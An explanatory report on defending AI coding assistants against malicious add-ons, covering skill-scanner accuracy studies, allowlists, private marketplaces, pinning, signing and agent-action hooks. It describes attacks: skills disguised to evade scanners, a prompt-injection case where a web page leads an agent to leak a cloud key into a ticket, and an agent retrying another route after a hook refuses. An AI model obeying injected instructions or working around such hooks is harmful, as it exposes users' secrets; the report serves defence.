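A developer who followed every scanner warning would have to avoid a large share of the skills on ClawHub. Yang and colleagues collected SkillSpector's results for 84,560 of those skills. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of them and reported at least one problem, however minor, in 91.4%. AI-Infra-Guard reported a problem in 55.2% of the skills it checked, and one rated high or critical in 28%.

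These shares are far too high to be estimates of how many skills are malicious. Koc and colleagues describe SkillSpector's findings as advice about risk, not accusations, and ClawHub does not block a skill because of them alone. But "do not install" is strong wording for advice. One skill on ClawHub uses the login on a user's computer to copy their meeting notes to local files. ClawScan judged it clean, while SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100. Both results make sense, since the skill openly does what it promises but also has access to private meetings. A user who sees only the score would probably think it was malware.

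The type of finding can be more useful than the score. In the ClawHub snapshot, SkillSpector reported dangerous code execution in 5.2% of the suspicious skills and 0.7% of the clean ones, so this warning separates the two groups fairly well. It reported data exfiltration (data leaving the machine) in 3.9% of suspicious skills and 2.9% of clean ones. Many legitimate skills have to send data, so a user needs to check what the skill sends and to whom.

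Companies that set automatic rules face the same problem on a larger scale. On skills.sh, at least one scanner flagged 19% of skills, but blocking every repository that contained a flagged skill would block 46% of repositories. On ClawHub, blocking every skill flagged by any of the three scanners would remove 53% of the hub. Requiring all three to agree would block fewer than 1% of skills, but it would stop at most 14 of the 206 that ClawScan judged malicious, because SkillSpector flagged only 14. A more practical rule would block known malware automatically and send other serious findings to someone who can decide whether the skill needs the access it requests.

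## How accurate skill scanners are

When two scanners disagree about a skill, their reports don't show which one is right, so researchers test scanners on skills already sorted into malicious and harmless. Several such tests were published in 2026. Cisco's scanner, run without an AI model, caught 2.5% of the malicious skills in one test and 91% in another, so it helps to know how each team built its test before reading the scores.

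### How researchers build a test set

Researchers either collect malicious skills that attackers have published or construct their own, often by inserting an attack into an ordinary skill. Constructed samples are easy to produce in large numbers, and their makers know what each one does. But a team usually works from a limited list of attack patterns, so its samples resemble one another. A scanner will catch most of them if its rules fit those patterns and very few otherwise.

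Real samples are repetitive too. When Yang and colleagues removed exact copies from one set of 703 real malicious skills, only 193 were left. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157 collected from ClawHub in April. Two publishers had uploaded 88% of the malicious skills. A scanner that recognises those two publishers' methods would do very well on such a sample but might still miss malicious skills from other publishers.

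*Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the public datasets overlap. It combined 8,414 records of malicious skills from 11 sources and found 7,539 different texts, which fell into 4,588 groups with a similar structure. The benchmark leaves out 34 texts that were labelled malicious in one place and harmless in another.

Labels are a problem even within one dataset. Yang and colleagues checked 157 skills labeled malicious in one set of real skills and confirmed only 95. They used 34 of the others as harmless examples and excluded the remaining 28 as risky or suspicious. They kept the original labels of the constructed samples because the makers had planted those attacks deliberately, but later found that six of those labels were also wrong.

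The final test set has 886 malicious skills, 243 of them real, and 591 harmless ones. The two sets of real samples also supplied 53 of the harmless skills. These are harder to judge than a typical skill because someone had once labelled each of them malicious.

A scanner that scores well on one collection of skills may do worse on another. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier that uses only the words in a skill's instructions. On a random part of the collection, it wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless skills. On skills from three sources not seen in training, it still caught 96% of the malicious ones but flagged 62% of the harmless ones. It had apparently learned what harmless skills look like in particular datasets, and treated unfamiliar ones as attacks.

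### Six scanners on the same skills

Studies often combine precision and recall into a single score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect scanner has an F1 score of 1. If precision and recall are far apart, F1 is closer to the lower one, so a scanner with 90% precision and 10% recall scores 0.18.

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published results for six scanners on their test set. The previous section described the designs of five of them. The sixth, skillscan-security, is a free rule-based scanner that no public hub uses. The team ran each scanner that needs an AI model with three models: Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, which anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For these scanners, the table shows results with the model that gave the best F1.

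| Scanner | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Seconds per skill | Model cost per 1,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's static engine | 7.4% | 0% | 0.14 | 0.05 | None |
| Cisco skill-scanner, no model | 36.1% | 12.0% | 0.50 | 4 | None |
| SkillSpector, no model | 52.0% | 17.3% | 0.64 | 1 | None |
| skillscan-security | 85.1% | 50.4% | 0.77 | 25 | None |
| AI-Infra-Guard, GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 0.90 | 110 | $553 |
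| SkillSpector, GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 0.90 | 21 | $162 |
| Cisco skill-scanner, Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 0.92 | 69 | $0.40 |
| skill-vetter, Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 0.94 | 78 | $1.16 |

Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 performed best overall, missing 62 malicious skills and blocking 37 harmless ones. None of the hubs in the study uses it to check submissions. Cisco's scanner with the same model caught slightly more malicious skills but blocked nearly three times as many harmless ones.

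ClawHub's own static engine caught 66 of the 886 malicious skills, and 61 of those came from one set of real samples. It missed all 95 in the other real set. Its rules seem to match a few known attacks and little else, which would also explain why it raised no false alarms on the 591 harmless skills. With a sample of that size, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.5%. ClawHub doesn't rely on this engine alone, so ClawHub as a whole probably catches more.

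Using a model helped every scanner that could run with or without one. It raised the recall of Cisco's scanner from 36% to at least 88%. The biggest gains were on attacks written in ordinary language. In one constructed set of mostly such attacks, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% of the malicious skills without a model and 97% with Qwen3.6.

More expensive models were not reliably more accurate. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter cost $506 per 1,000 skills, over 400 times as much as with Qwen3.6, and its F1 was lower, at 0.88. These costs are estimates from public price lists and exclude the time people spend reviewing the findings, which would be the larger expense for most companies.

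### What changes with the model

GPT-5.4 lowered skill-vetter's score because it flagged more skills. Recall rose by less than two percentage points, to 94.6%, while the false positive rate rose from 6% to 31%. SkillSpector also caught more with GPT-5.4 than with Qwen3.6 (94% against 69%), but raised more false alarms. Most model changes involved this trade-off, though its size varied a lot between scanners.

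The models differed most on real samples. Of the 95 malicious skills in one real set, AI-Infra-Guard caught 69 with Qwen3.6 but only 9 with DeepSeek-V4. Cisco's scanner caught 87 with Qwen3.6 and 37 with GPT-5.4. SkillSpector caught 91 with its rules alone, but only 46 after Qwen3.6 reviewed the findings. A company that chose its model from the overall averages could therefore miss many of the attacks that people actually publish.

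Zhao and colleagues found similar variation across five models on a test set of 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. AI-Infra-Guard's recall ranged from 61.5% with the open model GPT-OSS-120B to 94% with GPT-5.4. The team built its own scanner to make results depend less on the model. It uses a model only to translate a skill's instructions into simple program statements, such as "read this file" and "send it to this address". The scanner links these statements to the skill's code, traces where sensitive data goes, and applies fixed rules to reach a verdict. Its recall stayed between 90% and 98% with all five models. Its precision averaged 80%, which means it flagged about a quarter of the harmless skills.

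A weaker model can make a scanner almost useless. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) tested four older, mostly small models on the same skills, and the share they flagged ranged from 35% to 95%. A recall figure for a model-based scanner therefore means little without the model's name, and a vendor may change its product's accuracy just by switching to a cheaper model.

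### Why scanners get skills wrong

Yang and colleagues manually examined the mistakes and sorted 2,790 findings from the false positives by cause. The most common cause, at 36%, was access to passwords, keys or local settings. Almost half of the findings in this group concerned normal communication with an online service. The scanner flagged one blocked skill, which makes phone calls on the user's behalf, for sending an access key over the network. The skill was sending the key to the service that had issued it, which is a normal part of logging in.

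Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might be able to exploit. Outside input could reach the dangerous operation in only 1% of these cases, and even then the result would be a vulnerability, not malice. Mismatches between a skill's description and its behaviour made up 12%, and many of those were simply poor documentation. Instructions that sounded like prompt injection made up 10%. For example, one skill told the agent not to ask for permission before moving on to its third phase. The skill's author wanted the work to continue without interruptions, but a scanner flagged the instruction as an attempt to get around permission checks.

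When scanners without a model missed an attack, it was mostly because they failed to detect it, either because no rule covered it or because it was written in plain language. Scanners with a model often detected the attack but rated it too minor to block or dismissed it in a later review. This accounted for 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the scanner. In more than half of its misses, skill-vetter detected a malicious instruction but let the skill through because the folder contained no program that carried it out. The agent could still have followed the instruction or passed it on to the user.

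Making scanners stricter would only partly help. One skillscan-security rule, for undeclared network access, matches 48% of malicious skills and 29% of harmless ones. Blocking every skill that matches would stop more attacks but also reject nearly a third of harmless skills.

Some attacks also never reached the model because Cisco's scanner leaves out text above a size limit. This accounted for 39 of the 66 cases in which its rules and model both missed the attack.

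Yang and colleagues tried to correct the errors by adding two sets of instructions to skill-vetter. One told the model not to dismiss an attack for the reasons above, and the other described normal behaviour to accept. On 150 harmless skills from one benchmark, false alarms with GPT-5.4 fell from an average of 66 to 9, and the scanner also missed fewer attacks. F1 improved in eight of nine combinations of model and test set.

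The ninth used SkillSafetyBench, a benchmark that was not part of the main test, and its results are a reason for caution about the headline results. The overall winner, the original skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, missed about 109 of the benchmark's 154 malicious skills, a recall of 29%. The improved version missed 114. With GPT-5.4, the original missed only 52 and the improved version 32.

The definition of malicious also affects how many attacks a scanner seems to miss. Hossain and colleagues reported that VirusTotal flagged none of 19 prompt injection skills from ClawHub, and ClawScan flagged only 3. Across all 78 skills the team counted as malicious, VirusTotal flagged 15 and ClawScan 29. But one of the team's detailed examples is a social network client that stores user input without checking it. That is a vulnerability, which a scanner designed to detect malicious skills could reasonably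 not flag. The figures probably make both scanners look worse than they are at catching deliberate attacks, though VirusTotal's weakness at detecting malicious instructions fits what other studies found.

### One scanner, many results

Researchers have tested Cisco's scanner more often than most, so we can see how much its results depend on the test. Besides the studies already mentioned, *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 140 skills, and *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with its own scanner. The table shows the results for Cisco's scanner when run without an AI model.

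| Study | Malicious and harmless skills | What counted as a flag | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, six scanners | 886 and 591 | A high or critical finding | 36% | 12% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 80 and 60 | Any alert | 91% | 55% |
| Wang and colleagues | 839 and 545 | A high or critical finding | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *SkillGate* | 150 and 1,500 | A high or critical finding | 6.7% | 1.3% |
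| *SkillGate* | The same | A medium finding or worse | 47% | 17% |
| *SkillGate* | The same | Any finding | 82% | 86% |

The three *SkillGate* rows come from the same scan of the same skills. Changing only the decision rule raised recall from 7% to 82%. With the loosest rule, the scanner flagged harmless skills slightly more often than malicious ones, so its flags were of little use for telling them apart.

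The rule also explains much of the 91% detection rate. Truong-Le and colleagues used a separate set of skills to choose their threshold, which was a single alert of any severity. In their test, the typical malicious skill and the typical harmless skill each had one alert. With this threshold, the scanner caught 73 of the 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the 60 harmless ones. Its F1 score was 0.79, compared with 0.73 for flagging all 140 skills.

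Measured recall also depends on the choice of samples. In the test of six scanners, Cisco's recall without a model ranged from zero on one constructed set to 75% on another. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a similar range for Cisco, with recall of 2.5% on HarmfulSkillBench, 45% on MalSkillBench and 79% on SkillTrustBench. Adding a model raised recall on HarmfulSkillBench only to 5%, while skill-vetter caught over 86% of the same skills. Cisco's rules and prompts evidently don't cover the kind of harm in that set.

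The test of six scanners also used two of these sets. Cisco's scanner caught 45% of the constructed attacks from MalSkillBench and 75% of those from SkillTrustBench, almost the same results as another team got independently on the same material. This is fairly good evidence that the tool behaves consistently and that much of the spread between studies comes from differences in the samples.

How a team prepares the files can matter even more. Wang and colleagues gave the scanner only each skill's main instructions, without its scripts. Many of the scanner's rules look for dangerous code, so the 2.5% is almost no indication of how it would do on complete skills. Most of the malicious skills in this part of the test also came from a single source, which further limits the result.

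The same thing may have happened in the *SkillGate* test. Its 150 malicious skills appear to be one of the seven sets in the test of six scanners. Both teams used version 2.0.11 of Cisco's scanner and counted high and critical findings. *SkillGate* reported a recall of 6.7%, while the six-scanner test reported 64.7%. The six-scanner team had rebuilt each skill's scripts as separate files and turned on data-flow analysis. If the *SkillGate* team scanned only the instructions, that would account for most of the difference.

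*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports a smaller test in which Cisco's scanner caught 10 of 65 malicious skills (15%) and SkillSpector caught 20%. Cisco's scanner flagged none of the 13 harmless skills, but that sample is so small that the scanner's actual false positive rate could easily be 10% or more.

No single figure describes the recall of Cisco's scanner in every setting. For a company that scans complete skills and blocks high and critical findings, 36% is the closest match, because that test used complete skills, the scanner's own blocking rule and the widest range of samples. Turning on a language model could raise recall considerably, but the gain depends on the test. With the small model Qwen3:8B, Truong-Le and colleagues measured a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 67%. Zhao and colleagues tested larger models and measured an average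 recall of 90%, but the scanner wrongly flagged roughly half of the harmless skills.

### Adding evidence from running the skill

All of these scanners inspect a skill without running it. Truong-Le and colleagues tested whether running it improves the verdict. They installed each skill in an isolated container and had Claude Opus 4.8 use it for up to five minutes with dummy data. They told the agent to skip anything dangerous and record what it skipped and why. While it worked, other software logged the commands, network traffic and file changes. A separate group of AI agents running on Qwen models then judged the skill. The team varied only the evidence these judging agents received.

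| Evidence | Recall | False alarms among 60 harmless skills | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's contents | 68% | 21 | 0.70 |
| Contents and rule-based findings | 35% | 3 | 0.50 |
| Contents and evidence from the run | 79% | 5 | 0.85 |
| All three | 85% | 5 | 0.89 |

Adding evidence from running the skills raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.85, with more attacks caught and fewer false alarms. Rule-based findings alone made the judges too cautious about calling anything malicious, but they helped when combined with evidence from the run. The complete system caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills and raised 5 false alarms, while Cisco's scanner with Qwen3:8B caught the same number and raised 40.

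It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from running the skill, because the judges also received the opinion of a second and probably stronger model. Claude Opus 4.8 has to read a skill to use it, and its notes on what it refused to do become part of the evidence. A fair comparison would give the judges Opus's opinion of a skill it had read but not run. The test is also small, with one run per skill, and the team developed its detection patterns on other skills from the same sources.

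Running a skill doesn't prevent false alarms either. The system gave a harmless research tool a risk score of 92 out of 100 because the tool used an access key and its instructions included the vendor's normal installation command. It gave this score even though the evidence from the run was below the threshold for malice and the system had described the command as harmless in one of its findings.

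SkillSentry, a system by Li and colleagues, runs skills in a more controlled way. It first works out what a skill should need for its advertised task. It then performs that task four times, with and without the skill, both in an ordinary environment and in one that contains a decoy, such as a fake password file. If the agent touches the decoy only when the skill is on, the skill is the likely cause. SkillSentry reports a violation only if the action was completed, can be traced to the skill's files and goes beyond the advertised task. If the test can't trigger the suspected behaviour, the verdict is "unresolved" rather than safe.

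On SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry had a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 4%, while the scanners that used a model wrongly flagged 43% to 54% of the harmless skills. This gap probably overstates SkillSentry's advantage. In the test by Yang and colleagues, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had almost the same recall on a sample from this benchmark, and its scores imply a false positive rate of about 5%. A good scanner with a suitable model may therefore do about as well as SkillSentry on ordinary samples without running anything.

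The stronger case for test-running skills comes from disguised attacks. Li and colleagues tested four published methods that change a malicious skill's wording or structure but keep its effect. Recall for skill-vetter fell from at least 97% on two of the ordinary benchmarks to at most 22% with any of these methods. Cisco's scanner caught less than 5% with any method when used without a model, and between 28% and 98%, depending on the method, when used with one. SkillSentry caught at least 76% with every method, and falsely flagged 8% of harmless skills on average and 18% in the worst case. The four methods were not designed to make a skill stay inactive during a test run, as some malware does.

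### How many flags would be right on a real hub

In the test of six scanners, 96% of the skills that skill-vetter flagged with Qwen3.6 were malicious. But malicious skills outnumber harmless ones in that test set, while they are rare on hubs. An earlier survey, which Yang and colleagues cite, confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or about 0.16%.

Suppose a hub has 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious, and scans each one once with skill-vetter and Qwen3.6.

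- It catches 93.0% of the 160 malicious skills, or about 149.
- It wrongly flags 6.3% of the 99,840 harmless skills, or about 6,290.
- Of the 6,439 flagged skills, 149 are malicious, so the precision is about 2.3%.

A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flagged skill would need over 1,000 hours to check the whole list, and eleven malicious skills would be missing from it.

The calculation assumes that the survey's count of malicious skills is right. Counting only the 95 that were confirmed on review would lower the precision to about 1.4%. If skills were malicious at the rate found in the April collection from ClawHub (627 of 66,157), the precision would be about 12%. But most of those 627 came from two publishers whose skills ClawHub had removed by July, so that rate was probably unusual.

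It also assumes that the scanner does as well on the hub as it did in the test. With the 29% recall from SkillSafetyBench, it would catch only 46 of the 160. The false positive rate could be wrong in either direction. Some of the harmless skills in the test were unusually hard to judge, which would make the measured rate too high. But the team excluded risky and suspicious skills, which are common on hubs. A scanner would flag many of these too, producing more warnings, only some of them useful.

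A lower false positive rate improves precision far more than a higher recall. Cisco's scanner with Qwen3.6 would catch about 152 of the 160, three more than skill-vetter, but would raise nearly 17,800 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right. *SkillGate* describes a scanner designed to raise few false alarms. It searches each skill for 530 suspicious patterns and passes the two thirds of files that contain none. For the rest, a model reads only the text around each match. This takes less than a second per file on average. On the paper's test set, the scanner had a recall of 77% and a false positive rate of 1.13%. At those rates, it would catch 123 of the 160 and raise about 1,130 false alarms, so almost 10% of its flags would be right. The comparison is rough because the rates come from a different test, whose malicious skills were all constructed by hand.

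If a company's developers have installed 500 different skills, skill-vetter would raise about 31 false alarms, and on average less than one of the skills would be malicious. One person could check all the flagged skills in a day, but a hub that receives thousands of new skills can't give each warning that much attention.

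## Approved lists, private marketplaces and signing

A company can block add-ons by default instead of scanning every one, and allow only those that a named person has approved and that come from sources the company controls. Someone still has to review add-ons, but far fewer of them, and the reviewer can consider who wrote each one as well as what it contains.

### Lists of approved servers

A coding assistant reads its settings from several places, including files that the developer can edit. The company controls a separate set, called managed settings, which the developer can't override. Administrators can deliver these to Claude Code as a file on each machine, through device-management software or from Anthropic's servers. Managed settings can include lists of approved and blocked MCP servers. Claude Code checks these lists before it loads a server, and blocks any server that is on both.

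An approved list can't reliably identify servers by name, because a developer can call any server "github". Anthropic warns that an entry based on a name "is not a security control" and recommends using a remote server's address or a local server's start command instead. In September 2025, *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025) announced a test of GitHub's first attempt at an approved list, a policy that would allow only servers from a company's own registry. According to GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement*, that policy compares only names and identifiers, so developers can bypass it by editing a configuration file. GitHub now recommends managed settings instead.

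An entry for a remote server records an approved address, but the service at that address can change after approval. The calendar server from the earlier example would stay on the list after its new owner rewrote the tool description. Entries for local servers have a similar problem. A sample configuration in GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* approves a browser-control server by its start command, which ends in "@latest", meaning the newest version available. A company that copied this entry would approve every future version in advance.

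By default, Claude Code combines the company's approved list with any list in the developer's own settings, so developers can add servers to it. Administrators can prevent this by turning on a second setting, allowManagedMcpServersOnly. They can also deploy a fixed set of servers that developers can't add to. Either way, a server may disappear from a developer's session without explanation, so Anthropic advises telling affected users beforehand.

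### Private marketplaces

The managed settings usually restrict which marketplaces developers can install plugins from. A company can then run a private marketplace, typically a code repository that only its staff can reach. Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* lists four options administrators have for each plugin: hide it, offer it, install it by default, or require it.

Someone with the right access adds each plugin to a private marketplace, but that person may not have read its code. The marketplace can also list a plugin stored in a public repository, whose owner can still change the code unless the company has pinned it. Copying the plugin into the company's own repository removes that risk, including the route Plugin4Shell used, but staff then have to bring in every update themselves.

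Anyone who can change the marketplace can reach many machines at once. Developers can't turn off a required plugin, and its hooks and MCP servers run on their computers, so Anthropic advises administrators to review the hooks before requiring it. Anthropic's instructions contradict themselves about whether a direct push to the marketplace's GitHub repository triggers an automatic update. If it does, one person could send a new plugin to the whole company without anyone else seeing it. Whichever instruction is correct, the company can prevent this by requiring a reviewed pull request for every change to the repository.

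In Claude's web and desktop apps, a company's list of allowed marketplaces does not apply to plugins that users upload as files, or to marketplaces they added before the company set the list. Claude Code, however, refuses to install or update plugins from a previously added marketplace that is no longer allowed.

### Pinning as a policy

Lists and marketplaces are used to approve sources, and pinning narrows that approval to one version. According to Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace*, a catalogue for Claude Code can pin a plugin to a commit or, for a zip file, to a SHA-256 hash. Claude Code will not install a zip file with a different hash.

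A version number is much weaker, because it is only a label the plugin's author writes. If the author changes the code but leaves the label at 1.0.0, existing users keep their old copy and new users get the new code. Two developers could then have different code under the same version number, with only one copy reviewed.

The catalogue also needs protection, since anyone who can edit it can replace the pins. Claude Code can pin a marketplace to a branch or tag, but not to a commit, and the repository's owner can move branches and tags. Copilot also accepts a commit.

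When the assistant verifies a pin, it confirms that the files are the ones the reviewer saw. The reviewer may still have misjudged them, and the pin doesn't cover a remote server or packages the add-on downloads later. Pinning also keeps known flaws in place. The archived MCP servers that Glow Labs found would pass every pin check for years, so somebody has to watch for fixes and abandoned projects.

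### Signatures and skill cards

A publisher signs an add-on by calculating a hash of the add-on's files and signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed exactly these files. Unlike a pin, a signature can also show that the next version comes from the same publisher, so a company could accept updates from a publisher it trusts without approving each one.

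Signing skills would stop some attacks. For example, Holzbauer and colleagues found abandoned repositories that a stranger could take over, but the stranger could not sign a replacement skill with the original author's key.

A signature identifies a publisher but does not show good intent. Criminals can sign their own malware, and someone who buys the rights to an add-on may also get its signing key. Signing also fails if an attacker changes the code before it is signed. The altered version of Amazon Q went through Amazon's own release process, so a signature added at the end of that process would have been valid. The GlassWorm attack used stolen publishing tokens, so signing could have stopped it only if the developers kept their signing keys somewhere else.

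Skills have little of this protection so far. According to Koc and colleagues, ClawHub's review also produces a skill card, a standard document about the skill and its risks. Signing was still only a proposed final step when they published. NVIDIA already scans, reviews and signs its own verified skills and documents them in skill cards. A signed card would show who made its statements and that nobody had altered them since, but they could still be wrong.

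Anthropic's format for marketplace entries has fields for a commit or a file hash but not for a signature. GitHub's list of managed settings has no setting that requires a signature. Cisco's DefenseClaw records a hash for each item in its inventory but has no option to sign the result.

### What the assistants now support

GitHub added most of its controls during 2026. It introduced the restriction on marketplaces as a preview in June (GitHub, 2026), made the managed settings file generally available in July, and added the lists of approved and blocked MCP servers in August.

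| Control | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and blocked MCP servers | Yes, or a fixed set | Yes |
| Approved marketplaces | Yes | Yes |
| Required plugins | Yes | Yes |
| Pinning a plugin | Commit or file hash | Commit, with no reported fix for Plugin4Shell |
| Pinning a marketplace | Branch or tag | Branch, tag or commit |
| Requiring a publisher's signature | No | No |

OpenAI's Codex has a similar file for administrators, requirements.toml. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* offers hardened configurations for both Codex and Claude Code.

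The official MCP registry defines a common format for listing servers, which companies can also use for private registries. Microsoft's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, registries, and allow lists* explains that a registry helps developers find servers, while an allow list controls which ones they may use. The assistant has to enforce the allow list. Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist* describes a coding assistant that does this by blocking every server not in the company's registry.

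Amp also blocks all MCP servers if it can't reach the registry. This is safer than allowing everything, but a registry failure would interrupt everyone's work. Copilot similarly blocks any server that it can't verify or whose configuration is malformed, according to GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026). According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026), Copilot downloads these settings when a user signs in and refreshes them every hour, so a newly blocked server might keep working for most of an hour.

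Managed settings don't reach every session. A Claude Code session in Anthropic's cloud can't read a settings file on the developer's laptop. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can read that file when it runs on the laptop, but it never fetches the settings from Anthropic's administration page. A company that uses both products therefore needs to set its rules in both places. But on a machine that receives both, Claude Code by default uses the higher-ranked source and ignores most of the other without a warning. In GitHub's cloud sessions, the lists don't apply to MCP servers defined in a repository's custom agent profiles. GitHub suggests blocking unwanted servers with a firewall.

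A company with several assistants can also use a separate product to enforce one list across all of them. DefenseClaw can block any skill or MCP server not in its own registry. Administrators approve each entry individually, so approving one skill from a hub does not approve the rest of the hub.

### The case for curated collections

Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution*, published in June 2026, argues that companies should not let a scanner decide which skills to trust. Trail of Bits got malicious test skills past every public hub scanner it tried, and three of the four skills took less than an hour to make.

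The main argument is that an attacker can test a skill against a scanner and keep changing it until it passes. Better rules help only until the attacker adapts. The cost of scanning many skills also gives a hub a reason to use cheaper models and have them read less of each skill.

Trail of Bits also found that legitimate skills can look malicious. Anthropic's official skills for Office documents include a helper script with very suspicious behaviour, probably to work around a limit in Anthropic's sandbox. Cisco's scanner accepted the explanation in the skill and gave the script only low and medium ratings. A scanner that accepts such explanations can miss a malicious skill that includes a false one, but it will reject useful skills if it ignores them. Knowing that the skill comes from Anthropic is a much better way to judge whether the script is malicious than analysing it further.

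Trail of Bits advises against using ClawHub, skills.sh and similar hubs for agents in sensitive settings. It recommends that companies curate their own collections, know where each skill comes from, pin versions, and control who can add or update skills. It also publishes a curated collection that companies can start from.

One reply is that scanners still stop many known malicious skills, as skill-vetter did in the test by Yang and colleagues. Trail of Bits tested four skills its researchers had designed to get past scanners, so its result can't show how many ordinary attacks scanners miss. But skill-vetter missed most of the disguised attacks in the test by Li and colleagues, which supports Trail of Bits's main point.

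The other reply is that curation is slow and limits choice. In a course for administrators, Anthropic says the drawback of having a central team build and vet everything is "slower spread". Developers who can't get a skill they need may also install it on a machine or account the company doesn't manage, and the security team would then know less than before.

These replies are good reasons to keep scanning, but they don't show that a scanner's approval is enough. Curation helps because an attacker has to get into the collection before the skill's content matters. An unknown publisher on ClawHub can test a skill against a scanner repeatedly, but can't submit it to a company's private library. Inside the collection, protection depends on the reviewer, who could also believe a convincing false explanation. Nobody appears to have measured how often human reviewers miss malicious skills.

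According to Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization*, if an Enterprise customer has turned on scanning and hasn't chosen a publishing rule, a skill that an employee submits goes into the company's library as soon as it passes the scan. The smaller Team plan doesn't include scanning, and its usual default is to publish skills without any check. A company that wants a person to approve each skill has to select "Requires review".

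### One update through an approval process

Suppose a company has chosen that setting and uses the third version of a skill for writing release notes. The skill's author now wants it to support a second product and use an outside service to check grammar. The steps follow Anthropic's process, but the times are assumptions.

1. On Monday at 10:00, the author submits version 4. The system keeps a fixed copy for the review, so the author can't change it afterwards. Everyone else continues to use version 3.
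2. The scan takes a few minutes and finds nothing malicious, since many honest skills send text to an online service.
3. At 14:00, a reviewer opens the request, which shows every file and what has changed since version 3. The reviewer sees the new outside address, knows that the drafts often name customers, and asks for changes. This takes 20 minutes.
4. On Tuesday morning, the author spends 15 minutes removing the grammar check and submits the skill again. The new copy goes through another scan.
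5. At 14:00, the reviewer checks the differences for 10 minutes and approves the update. Everyone who uses the skill then receives it automatically.

The update took 28 hours and 45 minutes of work. The reviewer helped by knowing what the company puts in its release notes, information a scanner would not have.

If a company has 500 skills, each updated once a month, reviewing every update at 20 minutes each would take about 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. With 100 skills, it would take about 33 hours, so a company that wants to review everything has a strong reason to limit what developers can install. Checking only the 31 or so false alarms that skill-vetter would raise on 500 skills, at ten minutes each, would take about five hours.

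Changes to a skill's instructions need review as much as changes to its scripts, because the instructions alone can carry an attack. Some changes may come from an AI rather than a person. Anthropic lets Claude propose improvements to a company's skills, based on what it learns while working in the company's channels, and a person reviews each proposal. If Claude has read a message with an injected instruction, that review may be the last chance to keep the instruction out of a skill that many people use.

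According to Anthropic's course, no one can approve their own submission, but submissions from owners and others who can manage the library need no approval. They go straight into the library, after a scan if scanning is on. An attacker who took over an account with this access could therefore send a skill to the whole company, so the company should have few such accounts and protect them well.

If a bad version gets through, an owner can delete the skill from the library, and everyone who uses it loses it immediately. The deletion is permanent and removes all earlier versions, so the company needs its own copy of the last good one.

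Re-approval works only for changes that somebody submits. For remote MCP servers, the company still has to compare tool descriptions regularly and be able to block harmful actions by the agents that use them.

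## Watching and blocking what agents do

An agent can do harm even if every add-on it uses is approved. In the earlier example, an agent is asked to find out why the checkout page is slow and file a ticket. Suppose customers can read the tickets, and a web page the agent reads contains an injected instruction to copy the company's cloud key into the ticket. The agent opens the key file, then calls the ticket server's tool with the key in the description. A scanner would find nothing, because nobody has installed anything malicious. The company can still intervene at four points: inside the assistant, at an MCP gateway, in the operating system, or with a sandbox.

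### Hooks inside the assistant

After the model writes the call, but before the assistant sends it, the assistant runs the hook program and passes it the tool's name and inputs, including the full text of the ticket. According to Elastic, the program can return "allow", "deny" or "ask" in Cursor, and "ask" makes the developer confirm the call. A hook that searches for text in the format of a cloud key would return "deny", and the ticket server would never receive the request.

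After a refusal, the model receives the hook's message instead of a result and can try again. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) used this to correct agents that add outdated software packages to a project. Its hook checks the list of packages before the agent saves it, blocks the change if a newer version exists, and names that version in the refusal. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 42 runs and ended on the newest one in 39 of them. An agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash corrected 52 of 54 outdated choices. A company that waits two weeks before installing updates could use the same mechanism to enforce that rule. An agent following an injected instruction can also use its second attempt to try another way to carry it out, so the hook has to cover shell commands as well as MCP calls.

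Hooks provide more information about an action than about the reason for it. According to *Bistable by Construction* (2026), Claude Code's hooks don't expose the model's reasoning. Hooks also can't check what a server does with a call. If a local MCP server secretly reads the key file while creating a ticket, the hook receives only the call to create the ticket. Hooks that run after an action can record it but not prevent it. In Claude Code, successful and failed actions trigger separate events, so a log that uses only the success events omits every failed command.

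If the hook program itself crashes, Cursor lets the action proceed by default, though a company can reverse this. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) identifies a way an attacker might exploit such a default. Shaw built a system that applied one policy through a hook, an MCP gateway, a network proxy and a wrapper in the agent's code. In 1,865 comparisons, the hook, gateway and proxy always made the same decision as the wrapper. But the hook could not process calls that contained extremely large whole numbers, so it never checked them against the policy. Under the system's default setting, which allows actions after a failure, the hook left those calls to the assistant's ordinary permission checks.

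### MCP gateways

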